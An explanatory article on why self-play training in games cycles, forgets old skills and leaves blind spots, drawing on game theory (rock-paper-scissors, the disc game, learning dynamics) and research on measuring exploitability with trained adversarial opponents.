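# Why self-play cycles, forgets and leaves blind spots, and how much of a game's strategy space training must cover

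## What are self-play, exploitability and a non-transitive game?

Self-play trains a game-playing program by having it play against copies of itself and learn from the results. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. In a game, the reward is usually just the final result. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports that self-play has produced strategies beyond human expertise in Go, chess, poker and video games.

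A well-known weakness of self-play is that a program that has learned to beat its own latest version may not have become a better player, because in many games "better" depends on the opponent. Training can then cycle through the same strategies, or the program can lose skills it once had, or it can become stronger than any human on average and still lose to a weak opponent who plays oddly. A few ideas from game theory explain why, and rock-paper-scissors illustrates all of them.

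### Games as tables of payoffs

In a two-player zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other's loss. The game is symmetric if both players choose from the same strategies and a strategy earns the same payoff against a given opponent's strategy whichever player uses it. A strategy is a rule for choosing moves in every possible situation. In rock-paper-scissors, "play rock" is a complete strategy, while a chess strategy must specify a move for every position. A trained neural network that plays chess is one such strategy, and a strategy carried out by a network is usually called a "policy".

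Chess is not quite symmetric, because White moves first. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) makes it symmetric by counting two games as one, with each player playing White once.

Now write every strategy down the side of a table and again along the top, and fill each cell with what the row strategy wins from the column strategy. This is the payoff matrix. With 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss, rock-paper-scissors looks like this:

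| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| **Paper** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | 1 | 0 |

If f(A, B) is A's payoff against B, then f(A, B) = −f(B, A). A strategy ties with itself, so the diagonal entries are zero.

The three rows are pure strategies. A mixed strategy plays each of them with a fixed probability. Suppose an opponent plays rock with probability r, paper with probability p and scissors with probability s. Then rock earns s − p per game on average, paper earns r − s, and scissors earns p − r. The best response is whichever strategy earns the most. Against someone who plays rock half the time and the other two a quarter each, rock earns 0, paper earns 1/4 and scissors loses 1/4, so the best response is paper.

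A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone. In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each move a third of the time. Every reply to that mixture earns 0 on average, so neither player gains by switching. The payoff at equilibrium is called the value of the game, and in a symmetric zero-sum game it is always 0.

### Exploitability

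A policy's exploitability is how much more than the value of the game a best-responding opponent wins against it. In a symmetric game, this is the largest payoff f(B, A) that any strategy B can get against A. In rock-paper-scissors, always playing rock has an exploitability of 1, since an opponent who plays paper wins every time. Playing one move half the time and the other two a quarter of the time each has an exploitability of 1/4, and the uniform mixture has 0.

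When the two seats differ, the usual definition averages over them. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, write J for the first player's expected payoff and define the exploitability of a pair of policies (π₁, π₂) as

[max J(π₁′, π₂) − min J(π₁, π₂′)] / 2

where the maximum and minimum run over every replacement policy, π₁′ or π₂′. If both seats always play rock, this is (1 − (−1)) / 2 = 1, as before. A pair with an exploitability of 0 is a Nash equilibrium, and a player who follows it and takes each seat half the time can't lose on average to anyone. Rudolph and colleagues add that, in complex games, even a low positive exploitability tends to go with reliable winning in practice.

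A policy with low exploitability limits its losses against the worst-case opponent, but it may win less than other policies against weak ones. In rock-paper-scissors, the uniform mixture only ties on average with a player who always plays rock, even though always playing paper would win every game. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) gives this example and reports the same effect in Leduc poker, a toy version of poker. There, a near-equilibrium policy (exploitability around 0.00001) won only about 30% of what it could have against a badly flawed one.

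### Transitive and non-transitive games

Strategy A beats strategy B when f(A, B) is above zero. A game is transitive if, whenever A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. We can then rank all the strategies in a single order from worst to best. A game is non-transitive if it has any strategies where A beats B and B beats C but A does not beat C.

A cycle is a chain of strategies in which each beats the one before it and the first beats the last. Paper beats rock, scissors beats paper and rock beats scissors, which makes a cycle of length three, the shortest possible. Most games contain both cycles and strategies that are plainly better than others.

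### The self-play loop

The best-known example of self-play is AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go starting from nothing but the rules. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a loop with few moving parts:

1. Start with a neural network whose parameters are random. Given a position, the network outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result.
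2. Have the network play a game against itself. On every turn, for both sides, a search procedure uses the network to look ahead and then picks a move.
3. Score the finished game: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss.
4. Adjust the network so that its estimates come closer to the actual results and its move probabilities come closer to what the search preferred.
5. Go back to step 2 with the updated network on both sides.

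An earlier program, AlphaGo Zero, switched to a new network as the self-play opponent only after that network won more than 55% of its games against the best network so far. AlphaZero dropped this test and always played against its latest version.

In 100-game matches, AlphaZero beat the chess program Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, the shogi program Elmo with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses, and a version of AlphaGo Zero at Go with 60 wins and 40 losses. Silver and colleagues reported that it reached superhuman play in each game after less than a day of training.

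There were also decent reasons to expect self-play to work in general. One is that a copy of yourself is always an opponent at the right level. The Elo system, the standard way to rate chess players, gives player A a chance of beating B equal to 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating)/400)), so a lead of 400 points means winning about 91% of games and a lead of 800 means 99%. A program that trains against a fixed weak opponent soon wins nearly everything and has almost nothing left to learn from it, whereas a program that plays itself stays at 50%. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) makes this argument in terms of gradients, the signal that determines which way the network changes, which vanish when one side is far stronger. Another reason, given in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022), is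 that self-play training should already have found and patched any weakness that is easy to discover. The paper adds that idealised forms of self-play provably converge to a Nash equilibrium.

But Balduzzi and colleagues point out that the plain loop assumes transitivity, meaning that if version 10 beats version 9, it beats versions 1 to 8 as well. AlphaGo Zero's gate doesn't remove this assumption, because it compares the new network with only one old one. There was little reason to worry about this in chess and Go, where ratings kept climbing. Cycles seemed more of a problem for games with simultaneous moves or hidden information, such as poker and StarCraft. In such games a good player often has to randomise. Rudolph and colleagues observe that some learning algorithms can't represent a randomised policy, so in rock-paper-scissors they remain maximally exploitable however long they train.

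### Why a high rating says little about exploitability

A rating or win rate reflects a player's average results against the opponents it has faced. Exploitability measures how badly it does against the opponent best able to beat it, so a player can have a very high win rate and still be highly exploitable.

If three players, one who always plays rock, one paper and one scissors, play a long tournament, each beats one rival and loses to the other, so all three end up with the same Elo rating. Elo therefore predicts an even contest in every pairing, when in fact the same player wins every time. If ten more scissors players join the tournament, the rock player rises to the top of the ratings without changing its strategy. This also happens outside toy examples. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the Elo ratings of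 fixed agents could shift significantly when the set of agents in the evaluation changed.

Testing against a fixed set of standard opponents has a similar problem. According to *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026), it can reward brittle agents that do well by exploiting those opponents' quirks but are exploitable themselves.

Head-to-head results can hide how exploitable an agent is. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (Rubin, 2026) compares two agents for Legends of Code and Magic, a card game designed for AI competitions. One is ByteRL, the reigning champion, which plays straight from its network without search. The other is a new agent that searches ahead at every turn. The new agent won between 50% and 60% of its games against ByteRL, depending mostly on how much it knew about the opponent's deck. Rubin then froze each agent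 and trained an attacker to beat it. The attacker won 90% of its games against ByteRL but only 62% to 69% against two versions of the searching agent. The size of the difference is a bit uncertain because the settings of the two tests don't match exactly. For example, the searching agent knew the opponent's deck list in every attack run.

Claims based on ratings remain common. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls its agent for an online strategy game superhuman because it ranked first in every official weekly standing and under every recomputed rating, and had a lead over every rating band of the field and over each of the two strongest humans. These records are good evidence that the agent beats the people who play on that ladder, but weak evidence about how it would do against an opponent who studied it to find its weaknesses.

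### Measuring exploitability by attack

Exploitability can be computed exactly in small games, but this requires finding an exact best response, which means working through the whole game. Rudolph and colleagues did this in roughly 30 to 90 seconds for games with between 6 and 27 million information states (an information state is everything a player knows at the moment of choosing). Timbers and colleagues describe it as barely feasible for two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes, which has about 10^14 decision points. The version with unlimited bets has around 10^160 and Go has around 10^170, far too many to ever work through.

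The alternative is to *learn* a best response. If we freeze the policy under test, it becomes part of its opponent's environment, and training the opponent to win as often as possible is an ordinary single-agent reinforcement learning problem. An opponent trained only to beat one fixed policy is called an adversarial policy, and the fixed policy is called its victim.

The attacker's score is a lower bound on exploitability, apart from sampling noise, because exploitability is the maximum score over all possible opponents and the attacker is only one of them. In small games, exploitability can be calculated exactly, so the gap can be measured. In Leduc poker, Timbers and colleagues' neural-network attackers recovered 86% of the exact figure against a random player and 93% against a trained one. The exact calculation took 30 microseconds and the attack took 150 seconds, so the attack is only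 worth using where the exact calculation is infeasible.

Because an attack gives only a lower bound on exploitability, a successful one proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one might only mean that the attacker wasn't good enough. Timbers and colleagues trained their own AlphaZero-style chess agent and attacked snapshots from different stages of its training. The attack worked on the snapshot from 50,000 training steps and failed on those from 100,000 steps onward. Even so, opponents capable of beating the agent almost certainly existed, since it could not beat Stockfish above level 5. The researchers attribute the failures to the attacker never getting a first win, which left it with nothing to learn from.

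Because of this, attack results from different studies are hard to compare. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends using one exploiter, with the same algorithm and settings, for every policy being compared. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) trained a separate attacker for each seat in the bluffing game Liar's Poker. It presents its scores as lower bounds for the same reason.

In games like chess, a deterministic player either has a losing line or doesn't, so a grandmaster-level program with one obscure losing line and a program that resigns on move one are both maximally exploitable. Timbers and colleagues therefore suggest also looking at how much training the attacker needed, which separates the two programs quite well.

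### Cycling, forgetting and blind spots

Self-play cycles when each new policy beats the previous one but training gets no closer to equilibrium. Naive self-play trains only against the current version of the policy. If it starts with a policy that always plays rock, the successive best responses are paper, scissors and then rock again. Each new policy beats its predecessor by the largest possible margin, but exploitability stays at 1.

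A policy forgets when further training removes its ability to beat an opponent it used to beat. In the rock-paper-scissors loop, forgetting accompanies cycling because paper beats rock, but the scissors policy that replaces it loses to rock. In a longer game, a policy can forget without cycling back to where it began. It may be able to tell from the opening moves what sort of opponent it faces, so a single policy could often respond correctly to both an old opponent and a new one. Forgetting is the failure to keep both responses, and it can affect one skill while the policy improves against most other opponents.

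A blind spot is a kind of play that training never explored and that defeats an otherwise strong policy. Some children add a fourth move to rock-paper-scissors, the well, which beats rock and scissors and loses to paper. Suppose a policy has trained only on the original three moves and has learned the exact uniform mixture. Against the well it wins a third of its games and loses two thirds, so its exploitability in the larger game is 1/3, though nothing in its training history would reveal this.

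The failures therefore need different tests. Playing the current policy against saved old versions can catch cycling or forgetting. It won't find a blind spot, because no saved version plays the missing move. The practical tool for that is an attacker. Wang and colleagues used one to expose the most famous case, beating a superhuman Go program in more than 97% of games with a policy that loses to amateurs.

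These failures are harder to tell apart after the fact. Timbers and colleagues' attacker found a way to beat their own Go agent by steering the game to boards that the agent misjudged. Their best guess was that the agent had seen such boards only at the very start of self-play and had since forgotten that they were losing positions. If so, the apparent blind spot was a case of forgetting.

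## Why does self-play go round in cycles?

Each round of self-play only has to produce a policy that beats the current one. In a non-transitive game, a new policy can do this without being any better against other policies.

The rock-paper-scissors loop generalises to any game with a finite number of strategies in which every strategy loses to at least one other. Best-response self-play never stops in such a game, because there is always a strategy that beats the current one. Since the number of strategies is finite, it must eventually return to one it has already used, and it then repeats the same loop for ever (provided it breaks ties between equally good responses the same way each time). *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), a survey of the links between game theory and reinforcement learning, identifies this process with greedy policy iteration, the standard method of always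 switching to whatever scores highest against the present opponent.

Self-play works in a transitive game because each new version beats all the earlier ones. It can therefore never return to an old strategy, and in a finite game it ends at a strategy that nothing beats. Most games are neither fully transitive nor purely cyclic like rock-paper-scissors, so it helps to measure how transitive and how cyclic a game is.

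### Splitting a game into ratings and cycles

Balduzzi and colleagues prove that any symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of two simpler ones. In one of them, every strategy has a rating and the payoff is just the difference between the two ratings. In the other, every strategy's wins and losses cancel out exactly. The recipe is short:

1. Give each strategy a rating equal to its average payoff against all the strategies, itself included.
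2. For each pair, subtract the difference in ratings from the actual payoff.
3. What remains is the cyclic part.

Suppose A beats B by 0.6, B beats C by 0.6 and C beats A by 0.2. A win scores 1, a loss scores −1 and there are no draws, so a payoff of 0.6 means winning 80% of games and 0.2 means winning 60%. Counting 0 for play against itself, A's average payoff is (0 + 0.6 − 0.2)/3 = 0.133, B's is (−0.6 + 0 + 0.6)/3 = 0 and C's is (0.2 − 0.6 + 0)/3 = −0.133.

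| Pairing | Payoff | Difference in ratings | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 0.6 | 0.133 | 0.467 |
| B against C | 0.6 | 0.133 | 0.467 |
| C against A | 0.2 | −0.267 | 0.467 |

The remainder is a perfectly even game of rock-paper-scissors with a strength of 0.467. A rating system puts A first and C last, so it predicts that A beats C, but C wins 60% of their games. The equilibrium strategy plays A and C three times in seven each and B once in seven, so the lowest-rated strategy appears as often as the highest-rated one.

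Best-response self-play on this table goes from A to C, from C to B and from B back to A. The ratings don't break the loop, because A's rating lead over C (0.267) is smaller than the cyclic part opposing it (0.467). If the lead were larger than the cyclic part, A would beat C and there would be no cycle.

A non-zero remainder doesn't prove that a game has a cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each by 1. These strategies don't form a cycle, but their ratings come out at 2/3, 0 and −2/3, leaving a remainder of 1/3. This happens because Balduzzi and colleagues call a game "transitive" only if payoffs exactly equal rating differences, which is stricter than the usual meaning. They call a game "monotonic" if the payoff is an increasing function of the rating difference, as in the Elo system, and self-play works in those games too.

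The split also depends on which strategies are in the table. If we add a second copy of C to the example above, the averages become 0.05 for A, 0.15 for B and −0.1 for each C. B is now the top-rated strategy, although none of the strategies has changed.

### The disc game

Real training usually changes the policy a little at a time, in whatever direction raises its score fastest, rather than jumping to a best response. We can follow this process exactly in the disc game, which Balduzzi and colleagues use as their model of a purely cyclic game.

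A strategy is a point on a flat disc, which we can think of as an arrow v from the centre. The payoff is

f(v, w) = v·Ωw

where Ω turns an arrow a quarter turn anticlockwise and the dot is the ordinary dot product. This works out as the length of v times the length of w times the sine of the angle from w round to v. So a strategy beats everything less than half a turn behind it and loses to everything less than half a turn ahead of it. The centre ties with every strategy and is the equilibrium. Three points spaced evenly around a circle play rock-paper-scissors with each other, and moving all three closer to the centre makes their wins smaller without changing who beats whom.

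Now train by self-play. If the opponent stays fixed at w, the payoff to v rises fastest in the direction Ωw. In self-play the opponent is the current policy itself, so each update with step size η is

new v = v + η Ωv

Each step is at right angles to the policy's current position, so it moves the policy round the centre and never towards it. Each new version still beats the old one, by η times the squared length of v.

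With η = 0.1, each step turns the policy by about 5.7 degrees, so a full turn takes about 63 steps. After the first full turn, the policy always beats its versions from the last 31 steps and loses to those from 32 to 63 steps ago. Someone who tested each version only against the one from ten steps earlier would see it win every time.

Each step also lengthens the arrow by a factor of √1.01, which compounds to 37% per turn if the disc's edge doesn't get in the way. An opponent a quarter turn ahead wins an amount proportional to that length, so exploitability against any fixed set of opponents on a ring around the centre rises too. Smaller steps slow this growth but don't reverse it. With η = 0.01 the arrow grows by about 3% per turn, and with infinitely small steps the policy stays on the same circle.

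A modest rating component can make self-play converge. Suppose each strategy also has a rating of −0.05 times its squared distance from the centre. Each update then has a small inward pull, ten times weaker than the sideways pull at every point. At η = 0.1, this brings the policy about 27% closer to the centre with each full circle. Naive self-play can therefore make progress even in a game with many cycles, as long as the ratings rise towards the equilibrium. This is probably part of why the method did so well in chess and Go.

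Lechon-Alonso, Dennehy and colleagues (2025), in *Disc Game Dynamics*, show that essentially any symmetric zero-sum game can be written as a sum of disc games, either exactly or to any desired accuracy. A game with three strategies needs only one disc game. A ring of seven strategies, where each beats the one before it, loses to the one after it and ties with the rest, needs three.

With a single disc, we can also tell whether best responses will cycle from where the available strategies lie. If they all lie on one side of the centre, the one furthest round beats all the others and self-play stops there. If they surround the centre, each one is beaten by another less than half a turn ahead of it, so self-play never stops.

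Balduzzi and colleagues also tested self-play on Colonel Blotto, where two players secretly divide ten coins among three areas and whoever has more coins in an area wins it. Self-play's final agent did worse than the populations of agents that three other methods produced. When the researchers counted every agent self-play had produced along the way, it slightly outperformed two of the three. Self-play seems to have passed through a useful range of strategies that its final agent represented poorly. In a second allocation game, however, self-play still came last with all its agents counted.

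### Learning rules that never settle

Standard learning rules don't settle on an even mix of rock, paper and scissors, even though a policy doesn't have to be a single pure strategy. A network can output probabilities, so it could in principle learn to play each move a third of the time and stop there.

The replicator dynamic is a model from evolutionary biology in which the share of each strategy grows in proportion to how much better than average it does. If r, p and s are the probabilities of rock, paper and scissors, and the policy plays against itself, then

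- r grows at the rate r(s − p)
- p grows at the rate p(r − s)
- s grows at the rate s(p − r)

The proportional growth rates s − p, r − s and p − r add up to zero, so the product r × p × s never changes. At the equilibrium, which is the uniform mixture, the product is 1/27, its largest possible value. If a policy starts by playing rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each, its product stays at 1/32, so it never reaches the equilibrium and instead travels around it in a closed loop.

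*Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) proves that a large family of learning rules is Poincaré recurrent in zero-sum games with a fully mixed equilibrium, meaning one that uses every strategy. From almost every starting point, the learners come back as close as you like to where they began, infinitely often. Under each rule, a learner keeps a running total of what each move would have earned and plays the mixture that maximises this total minus a penalty for being too lopsided. One choice of penalty gives the replicator dynamic and another gives a form of gradient ascent.

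The proof relies on two facts. First, a quantity like the product above stays constant during learning, which keeps the learners from drifting off. Second, the dynamics preserve volume. If we describe each learner by its running totals and start from a small ball of possible totals, the ball can change shape but can't shrink to a point, as it would if all those learners were converging on the same totals. The result holds even if the two players use different penalties.

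In games where the equilibrium leaves some strategies out, the learners gradually stop playing those strategies and then keep shifting among the rest. Mertikopoulos and colleagues find only one case where play can settle down, which is when the game has a single equilibrium and it is in pure strategies.

The cycling is easy to miss because these learners do well by another common standard, regret, which is the gap between what a learner earned on average and what the best fixed strategy would have earned in hindsight. Mertikopoulos and colleagues show that these learners' regret shrinks at least as fast as a constant divided by the time elapsed, whatever the opponent does. A learner can therefore have almost no regret while its current strategy keeps circling. The guarantee applies to its average play, which approaches equilibrium in a zero-sum game and is the basis of fictitious play.

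The analysis so far assumes continuous learning. A computer has to learn in discrete steps, which makes things worse, as it did in the disc game. The discrete version of the replicator dynamic is called multiplicative weights, or Hedge. It multiplies each move's probability by e^(η × payoff), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Before rescaling, the total is always above 1 unless the policy is at equilibrium, so rescaling shrinks r × p × s a little on every step. From the rock-heavy start above, with η = 1, the first update cuts the product by 4.6%. The policy moves towards the edge of the space, where it almost never plays one of the moves. *On incremental deployability* (2018) includes a proof that the uniform mixture in rock-paper-scissors repels Hedge.

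Bailey and Piliouras proved in 2018 that fully mixed equilibria repel learners in this family that use a constant step size. Later papers proved that these learners can be formally chaotic in zero-sum games, so that tiny differences in the starting point grow into completely different histories. *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues, 2025) summarises these results and shows that large steps can also produce regular cycles. In rock-paper-scissors games with any number of strategies arranged in a ring, gradient descent with a large enough constant step goes round the ring in a regular way from almost every starting point, if both players start with the same strategy. This regularity helps the average of play, which still converges, but not the last policy, which is wherever on the ring training stopped.

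The theorems assume that each learner has the exact payoff of every move and can adjust each probability separately. A neural network learns from noisy results of sampled games, and a change that helps in one position also affects its play in others. So the theorems show that the basic learning rule doesn't prevent cycling, but they don't show that any particular training run will cycle. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* goes further and describes the last checkpoint of a zero-sum self-play run as the worst thing the run produced. That is true of the disc game with finite steps, but it seems too strong as a general rule, since AlphaZero's later versions were much better than its early ones.

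The limited evidence from deep networks is mixed. *GARIP* (2026) proposes regularising the policy by keeping it close to a running average of its past versions. Across five deep self-play loops, this helped only where naive self-play cycled, which implies that naive self-play didn't cycle in some of them.

### Which cycles are stable

Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026), in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, ask which cycles learning will settle into and stay in after a small disturbance. They cover games with any number of players, zero-sum or not.

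Biggar and Papadimitriou draw the game as a graph. Each node is a combination of pure strategies, one per player. An arrow leads from one node to another if a single player can switch strategy and do at least as well. They then check whether learners that follow a given loop of arrows will keep following it. For best-response learning, one trip round the loop amounts to multiplying by a matrix calculated from the payoffs. Roughly speaking, the loop is stable if the matrix has one dominant eigenvalue, greater than 1, and the direction of its eigenvector keeps the learners on the loop. They prove that a loop is stable under best-response learning exactly when it is stable under the replicator dynamic, so the same test works for both. They also show that a loop of more than four combinations is always stable if no arrows lead out of it.

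In the classic example, a game Lloyd Shapley published in 1964, two players have three strategies each and the payoffs are not zero-sum. Best-response learning in this game settles into a loop of six strategy combinations. The time spent at each one grows geometrically with every lap, and even the average of play never converges.

Play behaves differently in two-strategy zero-sum games such as matching pennies. Two players each show a coin, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. Whoever is losing wants to switch, so play goes round all four combinations. Under Biggar and Papadimitriou's matrix for this loop, the learners finish each lap exactly where they started it. There are infinitely many such orbits, one inside another, and a small push moves the learners onto a different one. Biggar and Papadimitriou call a loop like this persistent but not stable.

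This helps to explain why the details of an algorithm matter so much in zero-sum games. Learning in these games is balanced between spiralling in and spiralling out, so a finite step size is enough to send it outwards, and a small correction can bring it in. A small correction would not be enough in Shapley's game, because the cycle pulls learners back towards it. The test for stability is quick for a loop that someone has already proposed, but Biggar and Papadimitriou leave open how hard it is to find a stable loop.

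### Hidden information and simultaneous moves

In rock-paper-scissors both players move at once, so neither can react to the other. An opponent who has trained against a deterministic player therefore knows its move in advance. Hidden cards cause the same problem. Suppose one poker player may bluff with weak hands and the other must decide whether to call. If the first player always bluffs, the second player's best response (at suitable stakes) is to always call. The first player's best response to that is to never bluff, the second's is then to always fold, and the first's is then to always bluff again. As in matching pennies, every pair of deterministic policies leaves one player with a reason to switch.

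*Pure Saddle Points and Symmetric Relative Payoff Games* (Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper, 2010) shows that a symmetric zero-sum game with finitely many strategies has a pure-strategy equilibrium exactly when some pure strategy is unbeatable. This is because a strategy ties with itself, so it is a best response to itself if and only if nothing beats it. The paper calls a game in which every pure strategy loses to another a generalised rock-paper-scissors game. In such a game, a learner that can only represent deterministic policies has no equilibrium to find, and best-response self-play has to cycle.

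Some games with simultaneous moves also have an unbeatable pure strategy. Duersch and colleagues show that one exists whenever the strategies can be ordered so that, against any given opponent, the payoff rises to a single peak and then falls. Several standard models of competition between firms that choose at the same time have such a strategy if each firm cares only about doing better than its rival.

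In games like chess and Go, where players take turns and can see everything, an unbeatable deterministic strategy always exists. In principle, we can find it by working backwards from the end of the game. In every position one move from the end, the player to move picks the best result available. That settles the value of those positions, so we can do the same for positions two moves from the end, and so on back to the opening. Self-play in these games could therefore settle on an unbeatable strategy instead of cycling.

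But self-play may never reach an equilibrium. For example, if rock-paper-scissors had a fourth move, B, that beat each of the other three by 0.5, which means winning 75% of the time, then always playing B would be the only equilibrium. Yet best-response self-play that starts from rock would cycle through paper, scissors and back to rock without ever trying B. It chooses paper against rock because paper wins 1 and B wins only 0.5, and the same happens at each later step. Under the replicator dynamic, B's share keeps growing until B takes over, as long as B has some share at the start. This fits the exception that Mertikopoulos and colleagues identified for games with a single pure equilibrium.

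Imperfect players of a perfect-information game can form cycles in the same way. For example, one chess player may have an opening that beats a second player, who has an endgame that beats a third, who knows how to answer the first player's opening. Czarnecki and colleagues found that real games contain a great many such cycles among players of medium strength.

The limits of neural networks may also cause cycles. Balduzzi and colleagues count as strategies only the policies that a given kind of network can carry out, so the "game" depends on the network as well as the rules. Perfect chess is almost certainly not among those policies. Without it, there is no guarantee of an unbeatable strategy, and every remaining policy could lose to another. If so, chess as played by those networks would be a generalised rock-paper-scissors game, even though chess itself is not.

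A cycle would be hard to detect from within a self-play run. It takes at least three strategies to form one, and Balduzzi and colleagues point out that an agent that seems plainly worse than another may be part of a cycle that nobody has fully observed. If we have seen only rock and paper, for example, paper looks like the better strategy.

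## Why do learning agents forget how to beat old opponents?

In rock-paper-scissors, a policy has to give up an old win to gain a new one, but in longer games it can often recognise its opponent and keep both wins. A poker player can see how often an opponent raises, and a StarCraft player can send a scout to see what the opponent is building. A policy that starts losing to an old opponent in such a game has often forgotten a response it could have kept.

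People tend to confuse forgetting with cycling. DeepMind (2019) describes forgetting as the most salient drawback of self-play and illustrates it with rock-paper-scissors. But the two problems need different remedies. A StarCraft policy that practises against both an old and a new opponent may learn to beat both, but a rock-paper-scissors player who practises equally against rock and paper ends up always playing paper, which beats rock and only ties with paper.

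### A responder with two shared weights

We can work through the mechanism by hand with a very small network. It plays against one of two opponents, X or Y, and has two possible replies, "defend" and "attack". Its input is a pair of numbers, called features, which are (1, 0) for X and (1, 1) for Y. The first feature might stand for something both opponents do, such as sending soldiers early, and the second for something only Y does, such as building aircraft.

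The network has one weight per feature. It multiplies each feature by its weight, adds the results to get a score s, and defends with probability 1/(1 + e^(−s)). It should defend against X and attack against Y, so s should be positive against X and negative against Y.

The weights start at (2, 0), which makes the agent play well against X and badly against Y. The agent then trains only against Y, using the usual method of raising the log-probability of the right reply. Both of Y's features equal 1, so each update lowers both weights by the step size times the current probability of a wrong reply to Y. With a step size of 1, eleven updates take the weights to about (−0.5, −2.5).

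| Weights | Score for X | Chance of right reply to X | Score for Y | Chance of right reply to Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0), before training on Y | 2 | 0.88 | 2 | 0.12 |
| (−0.5, −2.5), after training on Y | −0.5 | 0.38 | −3 | 0.95 |
| (2, −5), never reached | 2 | 0.88 | −3 | 0.95 |

The weights (2, −5) would have worked against both opponents. They give Y a score of −3, as (−0.5, −2.5) does, so games against Y couldn't favour either pair. Only games against X could, and there weren't any.

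The damage to the network's answer to X depends on how much the two opponents' features overlap. If Y's features were (0, 1), training on Y would not change the first weight, and the network would keep its answer to X. Overlap can also help, because if X and Y called for the same reply, practice against Y would improve play against X.

Suppose instead that each update uses one game against X and one against Y, again starting from (2, 0). The chance of the right reply to X dips to 0.69 after three updates and then recovers. After eleven updates it is 0.80, and the chance of the right reply to Y is 0.87. Both keep rising towards 1. In this example, even a small steady share of games against X would eventually bring both chances close to 1, though more slowly.

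Another possible cause, according to Karthikeyan and Pant (2025) in *DiffFP*, is that standard reinforcement learning policies for continuous actions, such as steering, tend to spread their choices around a single best action. If passing on the left works against one rival and passing on the right works against another, such a policy can't keep both options open in the same situation. Karthikeyan and Pant argue that these policies often overfit to recent opponents and neglect earlier ones. Being limited to one option should matter most when the policy can't yet tell which opponent it faces, because otherwise it could choose the side that works against each.

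### How far back the training games go

In the example, the network forgot X because X disappeared from its training games. In a real run, old opponents disappear gradually. Programs like AlphaZero store recent games in a replay buffer, train on positions sampled from it, and discard the oldest games as new ones come in. Once a style of play has left both the buffer and the set of opponents, training no longer reinforces the network's answer to it.

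In *Reproducing AlphaZero on Tablut*, Lees and Matiisen (2026) describe this forgetting in a historical Nordic board game where 16 attackers try to capture a king guarded by 8 defenders. Their network had a large shared body with separate outputs for the two sides. During training, its results against its own earlier checkpoints got worse. The replay buffer held the last 8 rounds of self-play, so at round 50 the network trained on nothing older than round 43.

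They doubled the buffer to 16 rounds (about 4.2 million positions), added randomly rotated copies of the board to the training data, and played 25% of training games against randomly chosen past checkpoints. The larger buffer and the rotations together raised the final Elo rating, and playing past checkpoints raised it further, to 1235 points above a randomly initialised network. Because they introduced the larger buffer and the rotations together, we can't say how much of the gain came from the buffer.

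A longer replay buffer preserves games in which an old version of the policy chose the moves for both sides. Playing against a pool of stored checkpoints instead produces new games with the current policy's replies, which show whether those replies still work.

The choice of which snapshots to keep in the pool also matters. If a pool with 20 places always drops its oldest member, then after 100 snapshots it contains only numbers 81 to 100. *FootsiesGym* (2026), a benchmark based on a fighting game, instead uses reservoir sampling, which replaces members at random so that every snapshot so far has the same chance of being in the pool (20 in 100 in this example). The pool therefore covers the whole run. The current policy plays itself in 80% of games and a stored snapshot in the rest, with more games against the snapshots that beat it most often.

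### Measuring what a policy has lost

In the 1990s, researchers in evolutionary computation studied how to measure progress in programs that evolve against each other. They bred two populations of programs and scored each program by its results against the other population. This method is called competitive coevolution, and Nolfi and Pagliuca (2025) treat it as the same thing as self-play. Since the opponents change every generation, a program's score can rise because it improved or because its opponents got worse. A flat score can mean that neither side is improving or that both are improving at the same rate. Biologists call the second case the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place.

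Cliff and Miller (1995), in *Tracking the Red Queen*, proposed comparing generations by playing the current best individual against the best opponents from earlier generations. In self-play, the results form a table with a row for every checkpoint and a column for every earlier checkpoint, where each cell holds the row checkpoint's win rate against the column checkpoint.

If training makes steady progress, every checkpoint beats all the earlier ones. If training cycles, wins and losses alternate in bands, as they would in the disc game. Forgetting one skill looks more like a column that turns from wins to losses and stays that way. These patterns can be hard to tell apart in a short or noisy table. A more direct check is to resume training against both the current opponent and the one the policy no longer beats. If the policy learns to beat both, the earlier loss was forgetting. If it doesn't,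 beating one may be incompatible with beating the other, or the training may have been too short.

The simplest summary of a row is its lowest value, the worst win rate against any old checkpoint. An average can hide a serious loss. Suppose a policy wins 60% of its games against each of nine old checkpoints and 80% against a tenth, for an average of 62%. After more training, it wins 70% against each of the nine and 20% against the tenth. Its average has risen to 65%, and a rating based on these games would probably rise too, but its worst win rate has dropped from 60% to 20%. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues used the worst win rate to test AlphaStar, and found that naive self-play had a high Elo rating but was more forgetful.

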